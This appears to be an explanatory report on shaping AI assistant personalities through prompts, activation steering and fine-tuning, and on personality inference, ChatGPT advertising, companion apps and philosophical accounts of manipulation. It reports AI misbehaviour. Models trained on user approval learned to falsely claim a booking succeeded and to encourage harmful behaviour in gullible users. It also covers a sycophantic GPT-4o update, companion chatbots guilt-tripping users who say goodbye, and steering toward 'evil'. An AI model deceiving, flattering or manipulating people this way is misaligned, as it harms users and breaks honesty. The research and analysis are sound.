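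Describing a personality in a prompt takes far more computation than steering. Processing a 100-token description requires 1.6 trillion operations, while steering a 300-token reply requires about 1.2 million. The prompt is still cheap, though prices vary widely between models. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the description costs a hundredth of a cent each time the model processes it. An insurer whose assistant held 100,000 conversations of ten replies each would pay $100 in total for the description, or $1,000 with a model ten times as expensive.

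The vector may cost the insurer more than the prompt, because the insurer has to run a model itself to use a vector. Renting a graphics card around the clock at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year. Steering is almost free only for a company that already runs its own model.

### Does steering work better than prompting?

Steering produces a trait about as strongly as a detailed prompt does, and sometimes slightly more strongly. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found that steering beat prompting in 11 of 14 open models, by 4% to 16%. Combining the two did better than either alone in 13 of the 14. An earlier team had found the opposite about steering and prompting with a similar method, but Blas and colleagues think that team searched too narrow a range of steering strengths.

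Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. Steering was slightly better on personality traits but much worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51 out of 100, against 89 for prompting). A steering vector can change a model's manner but is poor at supplying the knowledge a particular character needs.

Language models did the scoring in most of these studies, but *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) also used human raters. Two copies of Llama 3 8B with different personalities talked to each other for ten turns. The raters judged which copy showed more of a given trait (guessing would be right half the time) and how natural the conversation sounded.

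The table compares the methods on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. For Feng and colleagues, "training" means ordinary fine-tuning on examples. For Cho and colleagues, it means their own method, in which a small network turns five trait scores into 64 artificial tokens at the start of the text. A second round of training then favours replies that sound natural and still show the intended traits.

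| Test | Prompting | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, trait score out of 10 | 9.43 | 9.60 | 9.61 |
| Bas and Novak, personality score out of 100 | 87.9 | 90.8 | – |
| Cho and colleagues, raters who identified the trait | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Cho and colleagues, naturalness out of 100 | 74 | 20 | 68 |

On the raters' original five-point scale, the steered conversations scored about 1.8 for naturalness and the prompted ones about 4.0. Insurers would not accept that loss of naturalness for a slightly clearer personality. But gentler steering might have sounded more natural. Cho and colleagues steered at several layers, with strengths set by a full five-trait profile, whereas Feng and colleagues found a single layer sufficient.

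Frising and Balcells had less success with steering. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and made their steering vectors from its impressions of 406 fictional characters. When the model had to pick the five statements out of ten that described it best, steering could move its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. But when the prompt described the model as an extravert, steering had no effect at any strength. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers.

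Their steering method may explain this. They added the vector only at the last token of the user's input, while the other teams added it throughout the reply. They also took the vector from a statistical model that predicts a trait from the activations, and the direction that best detects a trait may not be the best for producing it. *The Steerable Self* reports that vectors made by subtracting averages raised Big Five scores by about 25% in small Llama models, while vectors from predictive models were unreliable. Blas and colleagues also got their best results from subtracting averages, although Hoppe and colleagues steered successfully with vectors from predictive models.

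A deployer writes the prompt and chooses the vector, so it can make the two agree. A conflict between them matters more to someone trying to use a vector to restrain a model that has been prompted to be alarming.

### Traits that move together

A persona usually combines several traits, and the vectors for them can interfere with each other. Hoppe and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once. Combining separately made vectors hardly worked. Extraversion rose from 3.50 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, nearly tripled.

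They then made the vectors one after another, sometimes using activations that earlier vectors had already shifted. This raised extraversion to 4.20 and neuroticism from 2.88 to 4.1, and lowered agreeableness from 4.00 to 2.62. Perplexity still rose by 46%. The model was supposed to answer in under 15 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether these personality sliders would still work in a real conversation.

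Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in another small model, Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at full strength. Both traits were evident in 64 pairs. In 67, one trait masked the other, and in the remaining 40 both became much weaker. Lower strengths might have produced fewer failures.

Interference is likely wherever two vectors point partly in the same direction. Feng and colleagues describe the Big Five directions as nearly independent but found some overlap between nervousness and carelessness. Hoppe and colleagues found strong overlap between extraversion and openness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites another study in which the Big Five directions depended on each other.

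Cosine similarity measures this overlap. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the vectors for nervousness and carelessness are equally long and have a similarity of 0.3. Every step towards nervousness would then also move the activations 0.3 of a step towards carelessness. If an insurer steered its assistant to sound nervous, the assistant might also make more mistakes about what the policies cover.

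Human psychology is only a partial guide to such side effects. Blas and colleagues found that steering one trait changed others in a different pattern from the one psychologists expect in people. But *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personality affected models' test performance in the direction predicted from human research in 14 of 19 comparisons. For example, models steered towards high openness did better than those steered towards low openness on seven of eight tests.

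### Too much steering

Bas and Novak found that as they raised the steering strength, α, a trait usually became clearer, then faded as the text became incoherent. Across their trials, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored around 80 and 88. The steering averages may include strengths that no company would use, so they probably exaggerate the damage from a well-chosen strength.

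Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, looked for the strongest steering that kept the text fluent. They steered each model at two layers, one that worked best for the trait in general and one that responded most to the current prompt, with 80% of the weight on the first. On a five-point scale, this method moved Llama 3 8B's extraversion from 2.7 up to 4.5 or down to 1.5. It raised neuroticism from 1.6 to 4.0, but fluency fell from 4.3 to 3.4. The method was less dependable in the four other models. It raised neuroticism only from 1.0 to 2.0 in one, and it slightly lowered agreeableness in another instead of raising it.

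Bhandari and colleagues conclude that steering preserves a model's general abilities, but their results are mixed. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test stayed within about two points of its usual 69%. Making the model more extraverted lowered its score on 500 reasoning questions from 84% to 78%, at a steering strength of 4, the lowest in the range used in the study.

### Which traits a model resists

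Zeng and colleagues conducted the widest survey of what steering can change, testing 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10. The rest were "intractable". Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits and gpt-oss-20b had 18. Some personality traits that were easy to steer in Qwen3-8B were hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b.

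Steering had its largest effects on behaviour that developers try to train out, such as exaggeration, flattery and making things up. The audit also covered 17 ways a therapist might behave. A psychologist judged ten of them undesirable, and all ten could be steered in at least one of the models. One was premature reassurance, which an insurer could use to have a calm assistant hurry customers past a policy exclusion.

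Safety training stopped gpt-oss-20b from writing the "evil" answers needed to make a vector for that trait, so Zeng and colleagues made the vector from a modified version of the model with weaker safeguards. When they added it to the original model, the average score for evil reached 62 out of 100, although the model sometimes corrected itself while reasoning and refused. The audit didn't compare its vectors with random ones, so some of the measured effects may come from disturbing the model rather than from the traits the vectors represent.

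### Who can steer

Activation steering requires access to a model's internal activity. Anyone with suitable hardware has that access for an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded. Hoppe and colleagues ran their experiments on one consumer graphics card and warn that steering makes open models easier to misuse. A deployer that reaches a closed model over the internet can usually only write prompts or, for some models, pay for fine-tuning. The model's provider can steer it however it likes.

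This limits the insurer less than it seems, because a closed model with a good prompt can already be calm or alarming, and is probably more capable than a model the insurer could run itself. Steering would appeal to a company that wanted to vary a trait in fine steps, or to keep its instructions out of the prompt, where a customer might get the assistant to reveal them. Kirk and colleagues used steering to vary warmth in fine steps, giving their chatbot five levels of it.

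### Training on examples

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the new personality lasts without a special prompt or vector. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the company collects replies written in the desired character and adjusts the model to make such replies more likely.

Hoppe and colleagues object that a separate model for every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. A high and a low setting for each of the Big Five gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. But the insurer needs only two personalities. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 example replies of 200 tokens each would take roughly 100 million billion operations, which one graphics card can do in a few hours. Writing good examples takes more work than training, though another model can write them.

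### Training on users' approval

A company can also let its users' feedback determine the model's personality. It collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trains the model to write more of what users liked, releases the new version and repeats the process. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that many models go through repeated rounds of training on user feedback.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one task the assistant had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

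In another task, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made 2% of them "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give everyone else sensible advice.

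A simplified example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that 2 of 100 users are gameable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the other 98 approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs up. A model that recognises the two gameable users and gives them harmful encouragement instead gets 100. The gain is small, but nothing in the ratings counts against the harmful encouragement.

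But the model has to recognise gameable users. In this example, encouraging a user is worthwhile only if that user is more likely than not to be gameable. Since there are 49 other users for every gameable one, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users to justify encouragement. The simulated users' backgrounds may have contained clues that strong, because the researchers had a model write them from opposite instructions for the two groups. Williams and colleagues say the result didn't depend on calling the users gullible, but the groups still differed by design. Software's guesses about real people's personalities are much weaker evidence, so the same 2% would be harder to find among real users. If 20% of users were gameable, a clue would only have to be more than four times as common among them.

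The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then made subtler attempts to put the user off instead of lying about the booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the tests did not resemble conversations with those users.

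Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test with real users and that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings of their answers to factual and coding questions learned to mislead the raters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examine a related danger, that models become misaligned as they compete for audiences. El and Zou are optimistic that what models learn from simulated people can carry over to real tasks. If it does, the simulations are more informative and the danger is more serious.

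### Flattery that nobody planned

In a milder case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Frising and Balcells attribute the sycophancy to changes in how OpenAI trained the model on human feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* cites OpenAI's disclosure as an example of the risks of training models on users' ratings.

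The update shows that training can give a widely used assistant a personality its developer didn't want. It flattered people in general, so it is not evidence that a commercial model has learned to pick out vulnerable users. Eder and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot more when it shares their opinion, which suggests why training a model on user approval would push it toward flattery.

Users may also object when a company removes a personality they like. Frising and Balcells write that many people found GPT-5 dull and robotic when it replaced GPT-4o later in 2025, and OpenAI made the older model available again.

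Training on everyone's ratings produces one model for all users, even if it learns to treat them differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each person wants instead. It concedes that such a model would also learn which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person, and might gradually change their preferences to suit the company.

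### Measuring the effect on one person

Giving an assistant a chosen personality no longer costs much. A prompt costs a fraction of a cent, and even a small firm can afford fine-tuning. Finding out which personality works on a particular customer is much harder.

The insurer sees each customer make one decision with one version of the assistant. If a customer buys a policy from the alarming version, the insurer can't tell whether she would also have bought one from the calm version. Randomly assigning customers to the two versions would reveal only the average difference between the groups, which may hide the fact that the alarming version makes some customers less likely to buy.

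To measure the effect on her alone, the company would have to try both versions on her many times. Detecting a rise in her chance of buying from 50% to 55% would again take about 1,560 conversations with each version, or eight and a half years at one conversation a day. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take about 90 with each version, or six months. A companion app might collect that much data on a user, but the travel insurer never will. This calculation also assumes that her earlier conversations don't affect later ones, which is unlikely if she gets used to the assistant or becomes attached to it.

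Outsiders who want to check for manipulation don't have the company's sales records, so they have to run experiments like those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Its researchers tested conversations about public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, with real stakes so that they could observe decisions as well as opinions. They also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, separately from whether those tactics worked. An insurer can change its system prompt in a minute, and the new version might need to be tested again.

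## What commercial assistants know about users and how they earn money

The travel insurer will never talk to one customer often enough to learn which manner works on her, but a general assistant might. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and it can draw on what they wrote in earlier chats. It also carries advertising, so OpenAI has some interest in what its users buy. By the company's account, users choose ChatGPT's manner themselves and their chats help select the advertisements, which is more limited than matching a persona to each user.

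### Styles that the user chooses

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it expanded ChatGPT's preset styles to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how ChatGPT might answer the same request for job interview tips at different settings. The warmer answer begins "You've got this", and the cooler one begins "Preparation should include company research". It is hard to change a model's tone without also changing the content of its answers. OpenAI promises that turning warmth down leaves an answer just as long and complete, but in these examples only the cooler answer mentions researching the company or confirming the logistics.

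These settings differ from the insurance example because the user chooses the assistant's manner, knows about it and can change it back, and nobody has to guess the user's personality. The choice can still have effects the user didn't expect. A user who selects "More" warmth may only want a friendlier tone, but in Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, people with a warm chatbot became more interested in AI companionship.

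### What memory adds

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to refer to a user's past conversations as well as to facts it has saved. A user who mentioned a heart condition in March does not have to explain it again when planning a trip in June. Users can turn memory off, or open a Temporary Chat, which does not use or add to memory.

Memory lets ChatGPT adjust some of its style automatically. If a user once complained about long answers, it can keep later answers short without the user changing a setting. OpenAI also announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT could offer to update the style settings when a user asked for a certain tone. Language models in general also tend to match the tone of a conversation.

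ChatGPT therefore changes its manner automatically in a weak sense, by responding to what users ask for and how they write. It would go further if it estimated that a user was neurotic and then chose a persona that is effective on neurotic people. OpenAI's description of the style settings mentions no such step, and the menus have no option that chooses a style automatically.

The company does infer other things about its users. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that a model predicts whether someone is under 18 from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* that separate guardrails assess whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable. OpenAI uses both to withhold advertisements. But software that can recognise a vulnerable conversation could also be used to exploit it,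 so users depend on the company's policy for protection.

### How well a model can guess personality

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024), Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer people's Big Five personality traits from their Facebook status updates. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's questionnaire scores, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 across the five traits. These general-purpose models were about as accurate as software trained specifically for the task. For several traits, the estimates were more accurate for women and for younger people.

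A correlation of 0.29 means that the estimates account for about 8% of the variation in the scores (0.29 squared). Such estimates are useful to an advertiser with a million customers, but they predict any one customer's score poorly.

Conversations can reveal more than status updates, depending on what the chatbot asks. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) had people talk to three versions of GPT-4. One was told to draw out information about the user's personality, another to put more emphasis on natural conversation, and the third to behave like an ordinary helpful assistant.

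The table gives the average correlations and two calculations of what they mean for one person. The first is how often the model would place someone on the correct side of the average. The second is the chance that someone is above average in a trait when the model's estimate is one standard deviation above average. Both assume that scores and estimates follow bell curves.

| What the model read | Average correlation | Correct side of the average | Really above average, if the estimate is high |
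|---|---|---|---|
| Chat meant to reveal personality | 0.44 | 65% | 69% |
| Facebook status updates | 0.29 | 59% | 62% |
| Natural conversation | 0.22 | 57% | 59% |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 54% | 55% |

Guessing at random would be right half the time. The last row is the most relevant to the travel insurer's assistant, which mostly answers questions about policies. If it judges a customer to be anxious, there is about a 55% chance that she is more anxious than average. If basing the assistant's manner on customers' true neuroticism had an effect of 0.20, basing it on these estimates would have an effect of about 0.02. With 100 customers in each group, that is roughly 51 buyers in one group and 49 in the other.

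The insurer could build a better profile of each customer by having the assistant ask about more than insurance. People found the chatbot that probed their personality just as pleasant and natural as the conversational one, so the extra questions need not annoy customers. Even with the better profile, the effect would be about 0.09, or 54 buyers against 46.

Later work has not brought a clear jump in accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues tried several methods on interview transcripts, including prompting GPT-4.1 Mini and training models for the task. Every correlation was below 0.26. Wright and colleagues had more success in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), which used people's recorded streams of thought and daily diaries. The models'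 ratings matched questionnaire scores about as well as ratings by friends and relatives typically do.

The kind of text probably explains much of this difference. A diary is full of feelings and relationships, while a request to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about the user, and a more capable model can't recover information that isn't there. But ChatGPT may hold years of someone's chats, far more text than any of these experiments used. Guesses about Facebook users improve with more Likes, and guesses about ChatGPT users may improve with more chats, so the figures in the table may not be an upper limit.

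### Who sees advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. At first it showed them only to logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It now also shows them to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans see no advertisements, and neither do users OpenAI identifies as under 18. Free users can opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer messages and lose access to some tools.

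OpenAI's advertising business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A billion dollars is only about one dollar a year for each weekly user, although many of those users see no advertisements. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, from businesses and from developers who pay to use its models.

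The advertisement normally appears with a label below ChatGPT's answer. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also been testing a multi-picture format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image and disappears when the image is ready.

### How the system picks one

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* describes the first steps, and OpenAI's help page describes the ranking:

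1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It searches an index for advertisements whose own numbers are close to these.
3. Separately, a language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. The system ranks the eligible advertisements by several factors, including how relevant they are and how much the advertisers have bid.

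Suppose the anxious traveller asks ChatGPT instead of the insurer what would happen if she fell ill in Thailand. The system could match her question to an advertisement for travel insurance even if she never mentions insurance. It might also treat the question as being about personal health, in which case OpenAI's rules would not allow an advertisement. OpenAI also excludes advertisements from conversations about mental health and politics. Companies that sell health or financial products can still advertise in other conversations if they meet stricter conditions.

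Advertisers write their text in advance and never see the chat. They can supply "context hints", which help the system choose where to place an advertisement. An insurer could therefore write a calm advertisement and an alarming one, but it couldn't compose another in response to what the user had just said. This is a cruder form of message matching than in the experiments where a model wrote for each reader.

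The system can find such patterns without OpenAI knowing anyone's personality. Most campaigns are now billed by the click or use bidding that aims for a particular outcome, such as a purchase. If the alarming advertisement sold better in conversations with worried people, a system that predicts purchases could learn to show it there.

### Can advertisers change the answers?

OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter what ChatGPT writes. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its answer. To ask about the advertisement, a user has to share it by selecting "Ask ChatGPT".

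This account comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company is developing pilots with two outside measurement firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to evaluate whether advertisements appear in suitable conversations, which matters to brands. The pilots will not evaluate whether the answers are independent of the advertising.

Even if separate systems keep advertisers from influencing answers, OpenAI still has a financial interest in a chatbot that people enjoy and return to, because more conversations give it more places to put advertisements. OpenAI's stated principles include not optimising for time spent and putting user trust ahead of revenue. But training on users' approval can make a chatbot ingratiating without anyone intending it, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

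### Past chats and regional rules

Reports conflict on whether ChatGPT uses memory to choose advertisements, largely because the rules differ by region. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats plays no part, "at least not yet", which fits the European rules. OpenAI's help page, as of October 2026, states that past chats and memory can play a part when personalisation is on.

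| User's location | Without personalised advertisements | Past chats and memory |
|---|---|---|
| US and most other countries | Current chat, general location, language | Used if the user's settings allow it |
| UK | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Only with the user's consent |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Not yet used, because personalised advertisements are unavailable |

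The consent requirement comes from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The policy also allows OpenAI to use information from advertisers, such as purchases, to personalise advertisements for users who consent.

By late August 2026, OpenAI was asking users in Europe for consent only to personalise advertisements. People who refuse can still get generic ones, which OpenAI justifies on the legal ground of "legitimate interests". Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* describes a stricter June 2026 policy, under which OpenAI would serve advertisements only to people who had explicitly opted in and would not rely on legitimate interests.

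Outside Europe, users have two switches. One turns off all personalisation, so the system uses only the current chat and basic context. The other stops the system from using past chats and memory but leaves other personalisation on. After a user deletes their advertising data, OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove it from its servers.

### Customer lists and sponsored agents

OpenAI lets advertisers upload their own lists of email addresses or phone numbers and show a campaign only to the people on them (*Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*). This requires a list with at least 25,000 matched users. Advertisers can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid such lists in the European Economic Area and Switzerland for now.

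A large insurer that had scored its own customers for anxiety could, in principle, upload a list of the anxious ones and show them the alarming advertisement. The minimum list size prevents advertisers from singling out one person, but not from targeting people by a trait. OpenAI's advertising policies might not allow this.

Sponsored Agents are closer to the assistant in the insurance example. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced a test in which people who click an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI's promise about independent answers applies to ChatGPT's own replies, while a sponsored agent speaks for the advertiser. OpenAI's help page says that an advertiser sees only the messages a user sends to it directly, so the agent would not start with the user's history. But the model could guess at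 the user's personality from those messages.

The tools for measuring results are also improving. OpenAI is exploring experiments with outside firms to compare sales in regions that do and don't see a campaign. This would avoid the main weakness of the Facebook studies, in which the delivery system chose who saw which version. Most of the early results OpenAI has released are weaker evidence. For example, one firm credited ChatGPT advertisements with winning WeightWatchers customers at a cost 15.3% below the company's average for paid search, but some of those customers might have joined anyway. A test for the wellness brand Dose did find a statistically significant increase in sales, though none of these results concerns personality.

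### Meta and Anthropic

Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025) that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

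Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. When it began using other conversations for this purpose, it excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Elsewhere, people could adjust their advertising preferences but could not opt out unless they stopped using the assistant.

ChatGPT's advertisements appear next to the conversation that prompted them, so a user has a fair chance of seeing the connection. On Instagram, an advertisement prompted by a chat with Meta's assistant may appear days later, among posts from friends. Meta can also combine the chat with years of Likes and clicks, which should help it guess more accurately about a person than it could from either source alone. However, Meta's announcement concerns what people see in their feeds, not the assistant's personality.

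In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising. That removes one incentive to influence what users buy, although a company that depends on subscriptions still has a reason to keep users paying.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some commercial chatbots already put emotional pressure on users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They had GPT-4o play users who chatted for a while and then said goodbye, and classified the chatbots' replies.

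Five companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message 37.4% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika and Character.ai in between. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back. A sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, sent no such messages, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

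The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The increase was this large partly because few people keep writing after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The farewells also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app, so a company that uses such tactics to prolong conversations could lose customers.

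The audit can't show why the apps behave this way. A company might have written the tactic into a system prompt, the model might have learned it from training that rewarded long conversations, or the model might be imitating clingy characters in fiction. The experiments are good evidence that pressure from a chatbot can keep people talking. But they assigned the tactics at random, without regard to personality, so they don't show whether pressure works better when a company chooses it for a particular user.

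### Has a company matched personas in secret?

None of these practices is a documented case of a deployer secretly fitting an assistant's persona to users' inferred personalities for gain. OpenAI lets users set ChatGPT's manner and uses their chats to select advertisements. Meta uses chats to select posts and advertisements. The companion apps pressure users, but nobody has shown that they tailor the pressure to each user's traits. The Reddit experiment used secret profiling and invented identities, but its researchers inferred facts such as age and politics rather than personality traits, and they weren't selling anything.

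None of these examples shows a company doing this, but that is only weak evidence that no company does, because outsiders would find it hard to detect. A customer sees one version of the assistant and can't see the system prompt. Researchers could pose as many customers, half writing anxiously and half calmly, and ask the same questions about a policy. If the anxious customers got gloomier answers, the company still might not have planned it, since a model with no special instructions may respond differently to an anxious message. To find out whether the difference was planned, the researchers would need the company's instructions to the model or its sales experiments.

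The EU will require OpenAI to publish a record of advertisements by January 2027. Constantin reports that it must list each advertiser, the targeting criteria and how many people an advertisement reached. The record might reveal that an insurer aimed a campaign at a particular audience, but it would not show the tone the insurer's own assistant takes when a customer asks questions.

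## When adapting to a user becomes manipulation

An investigator who had the insurer's instructions and sales records would still have to decide which ways of adapting to a customer count as manipulation. Philosophers define manipulation differently, and their definitions conflict most when a company is open about what it is doing.

### Four versions of the insurance assistant

Suppose the anxious customer is choosing between a basic policy and an expensive one. Both cover hospital bills and an emergency flight home. The expensive one adds extras she is unlikely to need. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but there are four ways it could come by its manner:

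1. Chosen calm: she picks a calm manner from a menu.
2. Silent calm: the assistant infers that she is anxious and turns calm without telling her, so that she can follow the policy.
3. Silent alarm: the assistant infers that she is anxious and keeps returning to the price of the emergency flight, because anxious customers then buy the expensive policy. It doesn't tell her this.
4. Announced alarm: the assistant does the same, but first tells her that she seems anxious and that it will stress the dangers because anxious customers then spend more.

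No insurer is likely to make that announcement, but imagining it helps to show whether manipulation has to be secret.

### Is manipulation always hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it. Silent alarm is a clear case. It resembles the paper's example of a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst.

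If the customer chooses a calm tone for the assistant, the tone is not hidden, so it is not manipulation. If the assistant adopts that tone without telling her, the influence is hidden, but it exploits no weakness if it only helps her think. Susser and colleagues make the same distinction between nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. They see nothing manipulative in nutrition labels, but they suspect a cafeteria of manipulation if it puts healthy food at eye level to take advantage of inattentive customers. An undisclosed calm tone would be more like the cafeteria if it lulled the customer into choosing the cheaper policy, even if that policy was best for her.

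On this account, the insurer does not manipulate a customer by alarming them if it announces that it is doing so and the customer understands the announcement, because people can allow for an influence they know about. Susser and colleagues add that notice alone is not enough, because people also need to know who is influencing them, how and why, all of which the insurer's announcement covers.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, an online marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them, but she starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

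Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying to hide the tactic and failing. That can't be true of an insurer that announces it is trying to alarm people. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a customer who sees through a sales tactic has not been manipulated, so whether the seller manipulated her depends on how alert she was. Defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would solve that problem, but it still wouldn't cover the insurer.

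*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argues that secrecy is usually a good sign of manipulation, but an unreliable one for guilt trips and other emotional pressure.

### Does alarm bypass her reasoning?

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this is hard to make precise. Taken literally, "bypassing reasoning" covers little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis. It leaves out the alarmed customer, who still compares prices and thinks about hospital bills. But if every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview.

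A more promising idea is that manipulation makes reasoning worse. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions go wrong. Attention goes wrong when people dwell on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion goes wrong when it doesn't suit the situation. Silent alarm fits this account well because both policies cover the emergency flight, so the flight's price is no reason to prefer the expensive policy. If only the expensive policy covered the flight, the price would be a good reason to consider it, and it would be much less clear that the user was being manipulated.

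On this view, an assistant that deliberately alarms a user is manipulating her if the fear distorts her choice, even if it tells her what it is doing. Some people can discount a fear once they know why someone provoked it, and others stay frightened. Whether the assistant is manipulating her therefore depends partly on how she responds to the disclosure.

Some accounts also count pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, as manipulation. Bringing up the flight every time she hesitates is a kind of nagging, whether or not the assistant announces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation can't be strictly defined and that influences resemble typical cases of it to varying degrees. Alarm that the assistant announces lacks the secrecy of a typical case but still exploits a weakness, so it would partly resemble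 one.

### Indifference to her reasons

Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's attitude. Someone manipulates a person if they use a method to make that person do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows the person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" made people imagine a lazy manipulator rather than a scheming one.

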